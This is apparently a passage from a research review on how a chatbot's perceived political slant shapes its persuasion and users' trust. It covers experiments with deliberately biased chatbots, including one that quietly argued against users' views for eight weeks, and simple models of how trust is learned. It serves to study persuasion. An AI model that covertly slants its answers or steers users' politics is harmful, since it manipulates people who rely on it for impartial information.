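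In one task, people used a chatbot to learn about little-known political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most began by asking it what the topic was. Their views then tended to move towards the chatbot's slant, even when that slant ran against their party. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more favourable to conservative proposals than Democrats who used the ordinary one, and Republicans who used the liberal chatbot became less favourable to conservative proposals. The liberal chatbot didn't raise support for liberal proposals in either party, apparently because the ordinary one had already done so.

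In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They showed the chatbot a first plan, discussed it and then made a final one. Democrats advised by the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans advised by the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Supporters of both parties changed their plans most when the chatbot was on the other side, probably because their first plans were furthest from what it favored.

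If the out-group penalty were large, the chatbots should have had trouble changing the views of participants with opposing politics. But many of these participants may not have known that the chatbot was slanted against their side. Afterwards, 54% of those with a slanted chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant evidence that these people resisted its influence more than the others did.

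Knowing about bias may still be useful. Only about 50 people in each party noticed the slant, too few to detect a modest difference. The researchers also couldn't assign people at random to notice it, so those who did may have differed in other ways, for example by reading more closely and taking in more of the arguments. Timing may also matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants heard about the bias before the chatbot had written anything, so they could treat every answer with suspicion. Some of Fisher's participants may have realized it was biased only when a question at the end prompted them to think about it, after they had revised their budgets.

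The chatbots' slant was also subtle. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the ordinary one but emphasised different considerations. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one talked about a fairer society. A Democrat who reads that veterans deserve support may see nothing partisan in it. It is hard for readers to judge whether a message matches their own views when each sentence is agreeable and the slant lies in what the chatbot leaves out.

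### Whether people think machines are impartial

Labeling a chatbot with a party may have limited effect because many people think that machines don't take sides. Communication researchers call this the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that a machine's output has the qualities they associate with machines, such as objectivity. The Stanford marketing professor Zakary Tormala said in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that people believe AI has no intent to persuade, isn't inherently biased and has a great deal of information.

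In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) tested this in four experiments with 2,116 people. Everyone in a given experiment read the same message opposing their view, but the researchers varied who they said had written it. People rated a message about universal healthcare less biased when they thought ChatGPT had written it than when they thought another participant had (4.14 against 4.64). The gap widened when the supposed human author was an expert on healthcare (4.21 against 5.06). People also thought the expert was trying much harder to persuade them.

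Readers who disagree with an expert may suspect the expert of more bias than a stranger, because experts on a disputed policy often hold strong views about it. In the other experiments, on vaccination and gun control, Lu and colleagues compared AI models with a social media influencer and an advocacy group, which are even less neutral. So the results show that people think AI is fairer than humans with an agenda, but they may not think it fairer than a human without one. Lu and colleagues also measured mainly how open people felt to the opposing view, and they call their evidence of attitude change preliminary.

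The belief that a chatbot wants nothing could weaken party cues, which make people suspect a politician's motives. People who hold this belief would take a chatbot's rightward lean only as a sign of skewed data, which is a reason to adjust its answers a little but not to suspect it of lying. In their lighter warning, DiGiuseppe and Robison described the bias this way, as something ChatGPT might show inadvertently because of its training data.

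Their experiment also casts doubt on the idea that ChatGPT persuades people mainly because they think it impartial, since it kept about three quarters of its influence when people were warned that it was biased. The warnings may have left people's faith in it largely intact, but it seems likelier that most of its influence came from its arguments, because the same arguments work at least as well when people believe they are talking to a human. In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories equally well whether it was presented as an AI or as a human expert. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written policy messages and also found that the difference between an "AI" label and a "human"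 label was too small to distinguish from chance.

A more recent experiment suggests that the belief that AI is neutral may be fading, at least for health. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports on people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 and debated it with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. The researchers expected the AI label to help, but confidence in the theory fell by 7 points out of 100 among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13 points among those who thought it was a human. Those who knew also rated the chatbot as clearly less neutral, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap in persuasion.

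The gap may be slightly inflated because Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that they had been talking to a human. These may have been the more suspicious participants, and nobody was left out of the AI group for a similar reason. But the excluded people started with similar levels of belief, and the gap is large. Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences with chatbots and critical news coverage have made people warier, and that people are more careful about health than about other subjects. If so, chatbots' reputation for impartiality can change, and accusations of political bias could erode it further.

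People don't necessarily trust a machine more when they think it is less biased. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* describes an experiment on political news in which people saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones but trusted the human ones more. This may be because people doubt that a machine understands what it reports.

A reputation for fairness doesn't seem to stop people from noticing when advice on a sensitive subject visibly leans to one side, either. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 Americans advice about freezing one's eggs that leaned conservative, leaned liberal or was neutral. The slant affected how politically biased people thought the advice was, but whether the advice was attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT made no significant difference.

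A chatbot's perceived side may matter most when it gets people to listen at all. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how much more willing partisans were to talk with an AI playing a typical supporter of the other party than with a human supporter, when the alternative was reflecting on death. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) showed 1,450 Republicans social media posts endorsing statements by Trump, many of them false. Labels from an AI fact-checker reduced their engagement with false posts, while labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than human fact-checkers, but she didn't test that explanation. The labels as a whole lowered engagement only slightly, by 1.8 percentage points from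 57.5%.

### Influence in everyday use

All of these experiments paid people to read political messages or talk politics with a chatbot, which most people seldom do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The researchers built their own chatbot service, which 3,160 people used for ordinary tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbot quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

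The quiet campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, those shifts are roughly 1 and 21 percentage points. The quiet campaign's main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people in that campaign.

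If the out-group penalty took 28% off each effect, the open conversation would move about 15 people in 100 instead of 21, and the quiet campaign would still move about 1. A chatbot's perceived side can therefore make a noticeable difference when someone asks it about politics, as the voter did, but hardly any when politics comes up in passing. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot no perceived side, however, so this calculation assumes that the penalty works the same over weeks of use as in one conversation.

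Over weeks, a perceived side could affect a chatbot's influence more by changing who chooses to use it than by changing how much they believe it. The strong warning made DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, and in the studies of ideological fit, a chatbot's apparent similarity to its users made them keener to use it. If people act on these preferences, a chatbot's political opponents could stop using it before it has a chance to persuade them. Its remaining users would mainly be people on its own side, who are the least likely to look for its mistakes.

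## When users can see the errors

Even users who never look for a chatbot's mistakes sometimes learn of them. The voter's colleague showed her the real crime statistics, and she accepted them. The effect of many such corrections on her trust would depend on how she counted them, and simple arithmetic shows which ways of counting would let a chatbot on her side keep its influence.

### A simple model of learning

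Suppose the voter's trust in a source is the share of its answers she remembers as right, and that she starts with ten imagined answers before she has checked any real ones. If she thinks a chatbot is on her side, 8 of the ten were right, so her trust starts at 0.80. If she thinks it favours the other party, 2 were right, so her trust starts at 0.20. A neutral chatbot might start at 0.50. Each time she finds out whether a real answer was right, she adds it to the tally. This follows Bayes' rule if she assumes that the source has a fixed but unknown rate of accuracy.

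Now each chatbot answers 100 questions and gets half of them wrong, and she checks every answer. Her trust in the friendly chatbot becomes (8 + 50)/110, or 0.53, and her trust in the opposing one becomes (2 + 50)/110, or 0.47. The gap between them, initially 0.60, halves after the first ten answers from each and is less than 0.06 after all 100.

The friendly chatbot also loses the most from its first mistake. After one wrong answer, it drops from 0.80 to 0.73, a neutral chatbot from 0.50 to 0.45, and an opposing one from 0.20 to 0.18.

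Forgiveness gives a friendly chatbot lasting protection from error because it changes where trust ends up. Suppose the voter counts each of the chatbot's mistakes as half a mistake, perhaps because she puts them down to bad luck. After the same 100 answers, her tally has 50 more right answers but only 25 more wrong ones, so her trust is 58/85, or 0.68. As she checks more answers, her trust settles near 0.67 rather than 0.50, because she adds two right answers to the tally for every wrong one. A neutral chatbot would have to be right two-thirds of the time to earn the trust that the friendly one gets for being right half the time.

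When users start out with more trust in a chatbot and lose it slowly, they can seem to be forgiving its errors for a long time. The table shows trust over time in a friendly chatbot that is right half the time.

| How the voter learns | Before any checks | After 20 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 10 imagined answers, counts every mistake in full | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
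| Starts with 10 imagined answers, counts the chatbot's mistakes as half | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Starts with 100 imagined answers, counts every mistake in full | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

After 100 checked answers, the forgiving user and the stubborn one differ by only 0.03, so a researcher who stopped there couldn't tell them apart. The bottom row also describes a slow learner, who starts with ten imagined answers but gives each real one a tenth of the normal weight, because only the ratio of real answers to imagined ones matters. Hardly anyone checks a thousand of a chatbot's answers, so in practice a strong enough starting advantage might preserve trust in a chatbot almost as well as forgiveness would. But more feedback would eventually correct the stubborn user's trust, while no amount would correct the forgiving user's.

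The model doesn't account for the fact that people forget, that they don't always believe corrections, or that a chatbot's accuracy changes as its makers replace the system behind it. A user can reasonably decide that last year's errors came from an older version, which would make her slower to lose trust in any chatbot, whichever side she thinks it is on.

### Friends and opponents who sort shapes

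Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, tested whether people can learn who is accurate when they also know who shares their politics. In a task unrelated to politics, 154 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at coloured shapes and decided whether each one was a "blap", a category the researchers had invented. Participants were supposed to work out the rule by trial and error, but the labels were random, so they got about half right whatever they did.

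After each guess, the participant saw the guess of another person, represented by a picture of an animal, and then learned which of them had been right. The shapes were mixed with political statements, such as that lowering the voting age would get young people interested in politics. The participant agreed or disagreed with each one and then saw the other person's response.

These four other people were really computer programs. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on only 20%. In each pair, one was right on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%, which is no better than guessing. Each participant saw 20 shape answers and 20 political answers from each program.

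Participants then judged 120 new shapes. For each shape they made a guess, chose which of two sources to consult, saw that source's answer and could then change their guess. They expected a bonus that depended on their performance, so they had a reason to consult the accurate sources, but they no longer learned who was right. If they had no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time. Marks and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with small changes.

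| Source | Rated competence, 0–100 (first run) | Share of choices (first run) | Rated competence (second run) | Share of choices (second run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 75 | 33% | 72 | 33% |
| Like-minded, guessing | 69 | 30% | 67 | 27% |
| Opposed, accurate | 63 | 24% | 62 | 23% |
| Opposed, guessing | 56 | 13% | 58 | 18% |

In the first run, people consulted the like-minded guesser 30% of the time and the accurate opponent 24% of the time, and rated the guesser as more competent. Sharing the participant's politics raised a source's competence rating by 12 or 13 points, while being right about 80% of the shapes instead of 50% raised it by only 6 or 7. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone who is good in one respect is good in others. A statistical analysis suggests that people preferred like-minded sources partly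 because they mistakenly thought those sources were better at the task.

Most of the like-minded source's lead looks like a starting advantage. If people forgave their friends' errors, guessing should have hurt a like-minded source less than an opponent. But it lowered their competence ratings by nearly the same amount, 6 points for the like-minded source and 7 for the opponent. In the first run, the choices did suggest forgiveness, with a drop of only 3 percentage points for the like-minded source and 11 for the opponent. In the second run, the drops were 6 and 5.

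The learning model gives nearly the same ranking as the experiment without assuming any forgiveness. After 20 checked answers, trust is 0.80 in the like-minded accurate source, 0.60 in both the like-minded guesser and the accurate opponent, and 0.40 in the opposed guesser. The tie depends on the starting numbers, and a slightly stronger starting advantage would put the like-minded guesser ahead of the accurate opponent, as in the experiment. After 100 checked answers, the accurate opponent would lead the like-minded guesser by 0.75 to 0.53, so 20 answers may be too few for a good record to overcome a bad first impression.

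Real participants also seem to have learned less about accuracy than the model would. The accurate sources were right 30 percentage points more often than the guessers, but participants rated them only a few points higher. Participants were trying to learn a rule that didn't exist, and they saw each result for two seconds between political statements.

Several features of the experiment probably made politics count for more. Only people who answered at least 11 of 12 questions correctly about which sources shared their politics went on to choose (97 of 154 in the first run and 101 of 186 in the second). They didn't have to show that they had noticed which sources were accurate, so the results come from people who had noticed the politics but may have missed the accuracy. The 12 questions also came right before the competence ratings, so they could easily have reminded people of politics.

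The most quoted finding, that people would rather consult a like-minded guesser than an accurate opponent, has the weakest support. In the second run the difference was 27% against 23%, which could be chance. People who consulted a source were also about equally likely to follow either one. In the first run, when the source disagreed with their guess, they changed it 57% of the time for the like-minded guesser and 58% for the accurate opponent. In the second run the figures were 45% and 52%. Zhang and Rand (2023) point out in *Sincere or motivated* that these figures can't show how a source's politics affects its influence, because participants chose whom to hear from, and those who chose an opponent may differ from those who didn't.

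Marks and colleagues didn't include a source of unknown politics, so the gap they found could reflect a bonus for like-minded sources, a penalty for opponents, or both. A neutral source wouldn't necessarily have landed halfway. In the first of three studies in *Is trust a zero-sum game*, which examines what happens when institutions get things wrong, average trust was 5.00 for a mainstream source, 3.31 for a neutral one and 2.92 for one that opposed the mainstream. A mainstream institution has a reputation as well as a side, though, so this pattern may not hold for sources that differ only in their politics.

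Some philosophers think that consulting like-minded people can be a sensible way to look for the truth. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that a shared party can be a fair clue to whether a source is competent and cares about the listener's interests. By this argument, participants in the shape experiment may have chosen like-minded sources because they thought them less likely to give deceptive answers. But participants also rated those sources as more competent, which counts against this explanation. The argument better suits contested political questions, where an opponent has a motive to mislead. Even there, as the paper acknowledges, people can be exploited by their own side too.

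### Bias that fades with experience

Lois, Tsakas and Riedl (2023), in *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions*, got a different result when they gave people feedback over many rounds. In each round, a Democrat or Republican estimated something about a neutral or politically relevant topic, received information from a supporter of one of the two parties and revised the estimate. Over the rounds, participants gathered evidence about which sources were reliable. The researchers later published three experiments of this kind as *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025).

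At first, people relied more on information from their own party's supporters than from the other party's, especially if they had high affective polarization. This bias then declined, and sometimes reversed, as both Democrats and Republicans came to rely on accurate sources from either party. The learning model produces the same reversal. If a friend is right half the time and an opponent 80% of the time, trust in the opponent overtakes trust in the friend after 20 checked answers and stays higher.

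People learned about partisan sources in the same way as neutral ones. If they had been forgiving their own side, they should have taken longer to recognize an unreliable source from their own party than an unreliable neutral one. The experiments could have missed a small difference, but they are the most direct evidence from studies of human sources that sharing a party gives a source an initial advantage without protecting it when it makes errors.

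Learning also didn't depend on whether the information was political or neutral, or on whether people earned money for being accurate. Lois, Tsakas and Riedl take this as a sign that people wanted to be right anyway. Uncertainty about how reliable the sources were did hamper learning.

*Ethnic discrimination unlearned* reports a similar effect with ethnic groups. In a repeated trust game, players decide how much money to risk on a partner who may or may not give some back, and their ethnic bias in whom they trust shrinks with experience. The paper's explanation is that people who know nothing else about a partner rely on a general expectation about strangers that favours their own group, then replace it with a judgement of the individual after dealing with that person several times.

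Zhang and Rand's experiment helps explain why such biases can fade. In January and February 2021, 3,206 Americans rated the accuracy of ten nonpolitical headlines, such as one about a cardiologist's opinion of the keto diet, from 1 to 7. They then saw the rating of a Trump voter or a Biden voter and could revise their own. The rating they saw always matched the average rating from professional fact-checkers, so following it was the best strategy regardless of who gave it.

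Democrats moved less towards the advice when it came from a Republican. Republicans showed no such bias. For some participants, the revised rating was worth up to $10, and for the rest it was worth up to a cent. If Democrats had been ignoring good advice because they disliked taking it from Republicans, the larger sum should have made them swallow their dislike, but the bias stayed the same. It seems that they honestly thought Republicans were worse at the task. When asked which party's voters had done better, most Democrats did favour their own, and offering $10 for a correct answer didn't change that either. (In fact the two parties were equally accurate.)

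This belief was easy to change. Zhang and Rand told each participant that one party's voters had done better in 17 out of 20 comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who heard this about their own party became 12 points more confident that it was the better one, and those who heard it about the other party moved 19 points towards that party. If loyalty had been protecting the belief, people would have resisted the unwelcome result, and they didn't. The two shifts aren't strictly comparable, because people who already favour their own party have less room to favour it more. Zhang and Rand also didn't test whether the change in belief led people to take more advice from opponents.

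The imagined answers in the learning model represent an honest but mistaken belief about who is competent. If seeing a chatbot as on their side affects users' trust only by creating such a belief, users who keep seeing it fail will end up trusting it about as much as its accuracy warrants.

### Accepting the correction but still trusting the source

*Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* gives reasons for more caution. In its two experiments, a total of 735 people judged political headlines from one reliable and one unreliable source. After each judgement they saw a fact-check, then judged the same headline again. This let the researchers separately measure how much the fact-check changed people's minds about that headline and how much it changed their trust in the source when its next headline arrived.

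The researchers analysed both with a reinforcement learning model, in which a person moves part of the way from what she expected to what she found. The learning rate is the fraction of the way she moves. If the voter's trust in a chatbot is 0.80 and she catches it in an error, a learning rate of 0.2 lowers her trust to 0.64, while a rate of 0.05 lowers it only to 0.76. She might accept the corrected crime figure completely in either case.

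People revised their beliefs about the headlines nearly as well as Bayes' rule prescribes, although they did worse with politically charged content. They were more reluctant to revise their trust in the source. Party labels on the sources and fact-checks that went against a person's politics both weakened this kind of learning. People who revised their beliefs after fact-checks also tended to adjust their trust, but different conditions affected the two kinds of learning. For instance, deciding whether to share a headline made people better at correcting their beliefs but worse at correcting their trust.

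This pattern is worrying in chatbots because a user can accept every correction and still begin the next conversation with nearly as much trust as before. The voter would concede that crime rose by 2 percent and then believe what the chatbot told her about the state budget. Someone who asked her only whether she accepted the correction would wrongly conclude that the feedback had worked.

If party labels slow learning about friends and opponents equally, a friend keeps its starting advantage and an opponent its handicap for longer, but both disappear with enough feedback. This is the stubborn learner in the bottom row of the table above. Slow learning about a source therefore doesn't by itself mean that people forgive their friends.

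Giving less weight to unwelcome fact-checks could do more lasting damage. A source on the user's side mostly makes claims that suit her, so fact-checks are welcome when they confirm its claims and unwelcome when they refute them. Suppose that unwelcome fact-checks change her trust half as much as welcome ones. She then gives a friendly source's failures half the weight of its successes, so if it is right half the time, her trust settles near 0.67. For an opposing source with the same record, the weights are reversed and her trust settles near 0.33. More feedback would not bring either figure closer to 0.5.

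In this case she excuses her friend's error only because she is reluctant to learn from news she dislikes, not because of who the source is. She would therefore not excuse a friendly chatbot's mistake if it hurt her side, because she would welcome the correction. If the voter's chatbot had wrongly told her that crime rose under her own party's governor, she might hold it fully responsible.

Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that points to another lasting distortion. Participants predicted how financial assets would perform and watched other people do the same. They gave others plenty of credit for correct predictions they had agreed with, but hardly any for those they had disagreed with. People agree more often with their own political side, so this habit would favour that side even among users who blame everyone equally for mistakes.

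Suppose a friendly and an opposing chatbot are each right 80 times out of 100, and the user already agreed with 70 of the friendly one's correct answers and 30 of the opposing one's. If she gives them credit only for those answers, her trust will be 0.78 in the friendly chatbot and 0.53 in the opposing one. If she gives credit for every correct answer, it will be 0.80 and 0.75. Giving credit only for answers she already agreed with can't explain the results with the shapes, because all four sources there agreed with the participant about half the time.

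### Why the experiments disagree

The simplest explanation for the different results is the amount of feedback. In the shape experiment, people saw 20 checked answers from each source and then made 120 choices without feedback, so a mistaken first impression had little time to be corrected. Lois, Tsakas and Riedl kept giving feedback, and the bias faded. On this view, the two sets of experiments measured the same process at different stages.

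In their earlier paper, Lois and colleagues found that people learned faster when the evidence about a source's reliability was stronger. Weaker evidence makes a good source harder to tell from a bad one. Suppose one source is right 80% of the time and another 50%, but the user checks them against a fact-checker that is itself right only 80% of the time. The better source will agree with the fact-checker 68% of the time, because they are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. The worse one will agree with it 50% of the time. The fact-checker's errors shrink the gap between the sources from 30 points to 18, so the user needs many more answers to notice it.

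*Mechanisms of mistrust* builds this problem into an experiment on news sources. In one version, participants see a news station's endorsements, rate their confidence in a policy, and then find out which policy was better. In the other, they instead see only the endorsements of an "Independent Council" of experts who are helpful but sometimes wrong. The second version is closer to politics, where users compare a chatbot with other fallible sources and sometimes ask a chatbot to check facts.

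The two sets of experiments also differ in that fact-checks about whether a shape was a blap had nothing to do with politics. In the experiments with the 735 people, a verdict on a headline could embarrass the participant's own side, and those verdicts changed trust less. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Lois, Tsakas and Riedl also used political topics and found that people learned just as well.

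The remaining difference may be in the tasks people were given. To revise an estimate using a source's information, a person has to decide how good the source is, and a wrong decision immediately makes her estimate worse. Someone who rates a headline after reading a fact-check can get the answer right without thinking about the source at all. Chatbot users are usually in a similar position to the person rating the headline. The voter could correct the crime figure in her head without considering what the mistake implied about the chatbot's next answer.

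The form of the feedback probably matters for the same reason. Zhang and Rand's participants read a one-line summary of how each side had performed, and most of them changed their minds at once. People in the shape experiment had to remember four track records while answering political questions. A chatbot's users get no such summary. They come across its mistakes one at a time, weeks apart and on different subjects, and miss many of them.

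These explanations can all be true together, and they agree that a friendly source starts with an advantage, which all these experiments support in some form. They disagree about whether being seen as friendly protects a source's credibility when it makes errors. The evidence against this protection comes from settings with plenty of clear feedback, while the evidence for it comes from settings where a correction is politically unwelcome or where people can accept it without judging the source. A sensible guess is that people learn about a friendly source's errors in politics, but more slowly than on other topics, and that some never fully do.

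### Supporters who know that a claim is false

People can also accept that their own side got its facts wrong and still support it. *Processing political misinformation* tested this with Donald Trump's statements. Researchers told participants which of his claims were true and which were false, and measured before and after how likely they were to vote for him. The corrections lowered belief in the false claims, including among his supporters. But his supporters' stated likelihood of voting for him fell by only 0.21 points, and Democrats' rose by 0.05. For most participants, changes in belief had little to do with changes in voting intention.

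Republicans who didn't support Trump became 0.44 points more likely to vote for him after being told that some of his claims were false, which seems odd. The study's design may explain this. *Does truth matter to voters*, an Australian follow-up, points out that participants saw as many accurate statements as inaccurate ones, so confirming the accurate ones may have offset the harm. In the learning model, four true and four false statements would lower a supporter's trust from 0.80 to 0.67 and raise a sceptic's from 0.20 to 0.33. The supporters and the sceptical Republicans did move in those directions, but Democrats, who should also have moved up, hardly did.

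The other explanation the follow-up discusses is that voters may not care much whether politicians tell the truth. Swire‐Thompson, Ecker and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations by changing the mix of true and false statements from Republican and Democratic politicians. When true and false statements were equally common, people stopped believing the false ones but felt no worse about the politician. When false statements were much more common, people felt worse about politicians of both parties, but the effect was extremely small.

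Even a poor record, with each falsehood pointed out, barely changed how people felt about the candidate, so a balanced mix of true and false statements wasn't the main reason support held up. In *Political fake news* (2019), a news report on the experiment, one of the researchers, psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, suggests that supporters may see their candidate's false statements as honest errors, and that seeming inaccurate may hurt a politician less than seeming inauthentic.

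This is much weaker evidence about chatbots than it appears, because supporting a politician isn't the same as believing him. A voter can think that a candidate often gets his numbers wrong and still want his tax policy. Measures of feelings and voting intentions don't show whether she would believe his next claim, which is what matters with a chatbot. People also use chatbots mainly to get answers. A chatbot that keeps giving wrong ones offers nothing like a tax policy to make up for them, so known mistakes should hurt its standing with users more than they hurt a politician's standing with voters.

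The idea of an honest error does apply to chatbots. Many people believe that a machine has no motive to deceive them, so they may excuse mistakes by any chatbot, even a neutral one, as honest errors. That would slow the loss of trust but would not especially protect a chatbot on the user's side. The exception would be a chatbot that the user thinks favours the other party. She may already suspect it of slanting its answers, and she would see a wrong crime figure that suited the other party as proof.

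## When users cannot see the errors

Few users get the kind of check on a political answer that the voter got from her colleague. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so mistakes are hard for them to spot. Evidence may arrive months later and have more than one explanation. If a chatbot predicts that a tax cut will raise growth and growth then falls, the chatbot may have been wrong, or a recession abroad may have outweighed the tax cut's effect. Some political and historical questions never get a settled answer.

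A user who cannot see a chatbot's errors still has to decide how far to trust it. She can go by its reputation or by how well it writes. She can also judge every answer by whether it agrees with what she already thinks.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

It is reasonable for users to judge a source by whether it agrees with them. Two people who know a subject well will usually give the same answer, because there is only one right answer. But the method works poorly when the user knows little, and it can fail completely when the source's answers depend on the user's.

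Suppose the voter answers a series of two-option questions, such as whether crime rose or fell in a given year, and gets 60% right. She compares her answers with those of two sources. One is an expert who works independently of her and is right 90% of the time. They agree 58% of the time, with both right in 54% of cases (0.6 × 0.9) and both wrong in 4% (0.4 × 0.1). The other source repeats her answer 80% of the time and flips a coin for the rest. It agrees with her 90% of the time, because half of the coin flips also match her answer. It is right 58% of the time, with 48% from repeating her correct answers (0.8 × 0.6) and 10% from correct coin flips (0.2 × 0.5).

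If she ranks the two by how often they agree with her, the echo beats the expert by 32 percentage points. Even a perfect expert would look far worse than the echo. When a user is right with probability *a* and an independent source with probability *b*, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). For the voter, that comes to 50% for a source that guesses and 60% for one that is always right. This range narrows as her own accuracy falls toward 50%, at which point every independent source would agree with her half the time, however accurate it was.

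She could do better by counting only the questions she feels sure about. Suppose she scores 60% because she knows the answers to a fifth of the questions and guesses the rest. On the questions she knows, the expert and the echo each agree with her 90% of the time, so she no longer prefers the worse source, but she still can't tell which is better. Even this improvement depends on her confidence being justified. If she were right on only 55% of the questions she felt sure about, the expert would agree with her on 54% of them and the echo still on 90%.

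Few real sources are this extreme. A chatbot that leans towards a party doesn't copy its users, but it will make many of the same mistakes if its training text contains the mistaken claims they have read. A chatbot that adapts its answers to the user's politics comes closer to echoing the user.

### How people judge advisers without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people use agreement and their own confidence in this way. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, then said which box held more and how sure they were. They then heard an adviser's opinion in a recorded voice and could revise their answer. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about 71% right unaided. In each experiment, about half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was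 wrong, and the others heard no tone. The researchers asked participants to rate the advisers and measured each adviser's influence, meaning how far the adviser's opinion shifted participants' confidence.

In the first experiment, 46 people each met four advisers who were right either 60% or 80% of the time. The advisers' errors were independent of the participants' errors. The accurate advisers influenced people more, and the difference was about as large for people who got no feedback as for those who did. People without feedback probably judged the advisers by how often they agreed with them. At the participants' level of skill, the better advisers would have agreed with them about 63% of the time and the worse ones about 54%, and each person heard from each adviser about a hundred times.

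The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, while another was right 60% of the time and agreed 80% of the time. Without feedback, people rated advisers by how often they agreed, regardless of accuracy. Their influence scores reflected both, but agreement counted for more. Relying on agreement was a mistake because the agreeable, inaccurate adviser agreed with people slightly more often when they were wrong than when they were right, so its agreement should have made them less sure of themselves. People who got feedback gave accuracy much more weight in their ratings, though they still trusted an adviser somewhat more for agreeing with them.

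In the third experiment, all the advisers were right about 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often overall, but at different moments. One tended to back people's correct answers when they were already sure, another when they were unsure, and a third showed neither pattern. Without feedback, people gave their highest ratings to the adviser who backed them when they were sure. With feedback, they preferred the one who backed them when they were unsure, which makes sense because support adds little when someone is already sure. Each group had only about two dozen people, and without feedback the top-rated adviser was reliably ahead of only one of the other two, so the details may not hold up. The broader finding is that people without feedback use their own certainty to judge other people's answers.

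Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated what would happen if everyone in a network learned whom to trust by rules like these. Half of the simulated agents initially expected one answer to be more common and half expected the other, but the two halves were equally accurate. When the agents always learned the right answer, they came to trust both halves equally. As feedback became rarer, they increasingly trusted agents who shared their starting bias. When agents could also choose whom to consult, both halves kept their biases, which grew more extreme in some runs with little feedback. The agents had no party labels or feelings of loyalty, so a preference for one's own side can, at least in principle, develop from agreement alone.

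Real people favour agreement less than the simplest version of this rule predicts. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine later experiments on a total of 360 people, who got to know two advisers and then chose which to consult. Without feedback, they chose the more agreeable of two roughly equally accurate advisers 61–63% of the time. When choosing between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, they picked the agreeable one 46% of the time in a dot task and 51% in a task about historical dates. Neither figure differed reliably from an even split, and some people always chose one adviser while others always chose the other. When the dates task included feedback, people chose the agreeable adviser only 17% of the time.

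People's confidence in their own answers may explain the even split. In the dot task, both advisers agreed with people's correct answers 80% of the time and differed only in how they responded to wrong ones. Someone who judged the advisers only on answers she felt sure of, which were mostly correct, would have seen little difference between them.

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three randomized experiments with decision aids based on machine learning. When people knew nothing about a model's performance, they relied on it more the more it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. This pattern changed once they learned how well the model did overall.

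Users may also care more about whether an AI shares their reasons than whether it gives the answer they favour. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people answered a questionnaire about their values, then read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. People most often wanted to consult the adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against (40% of choices). A user might therefore welcome a friendly chatbot that sometimes disagrees with her, provided it seems to care about the same things. But Park and colleagues inferred which option each person favoured from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with this adviser's recommendation. The preference for this adviser also weakened when people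 thought about using the advisers for new tasks.

### Chatbots that were always wrong

Jones and colleagues studied conversations with chatbots whose accuracy they controlled. In each of their four experiments, people first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the water in a pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard (it falls). People got only about half of the questions right.

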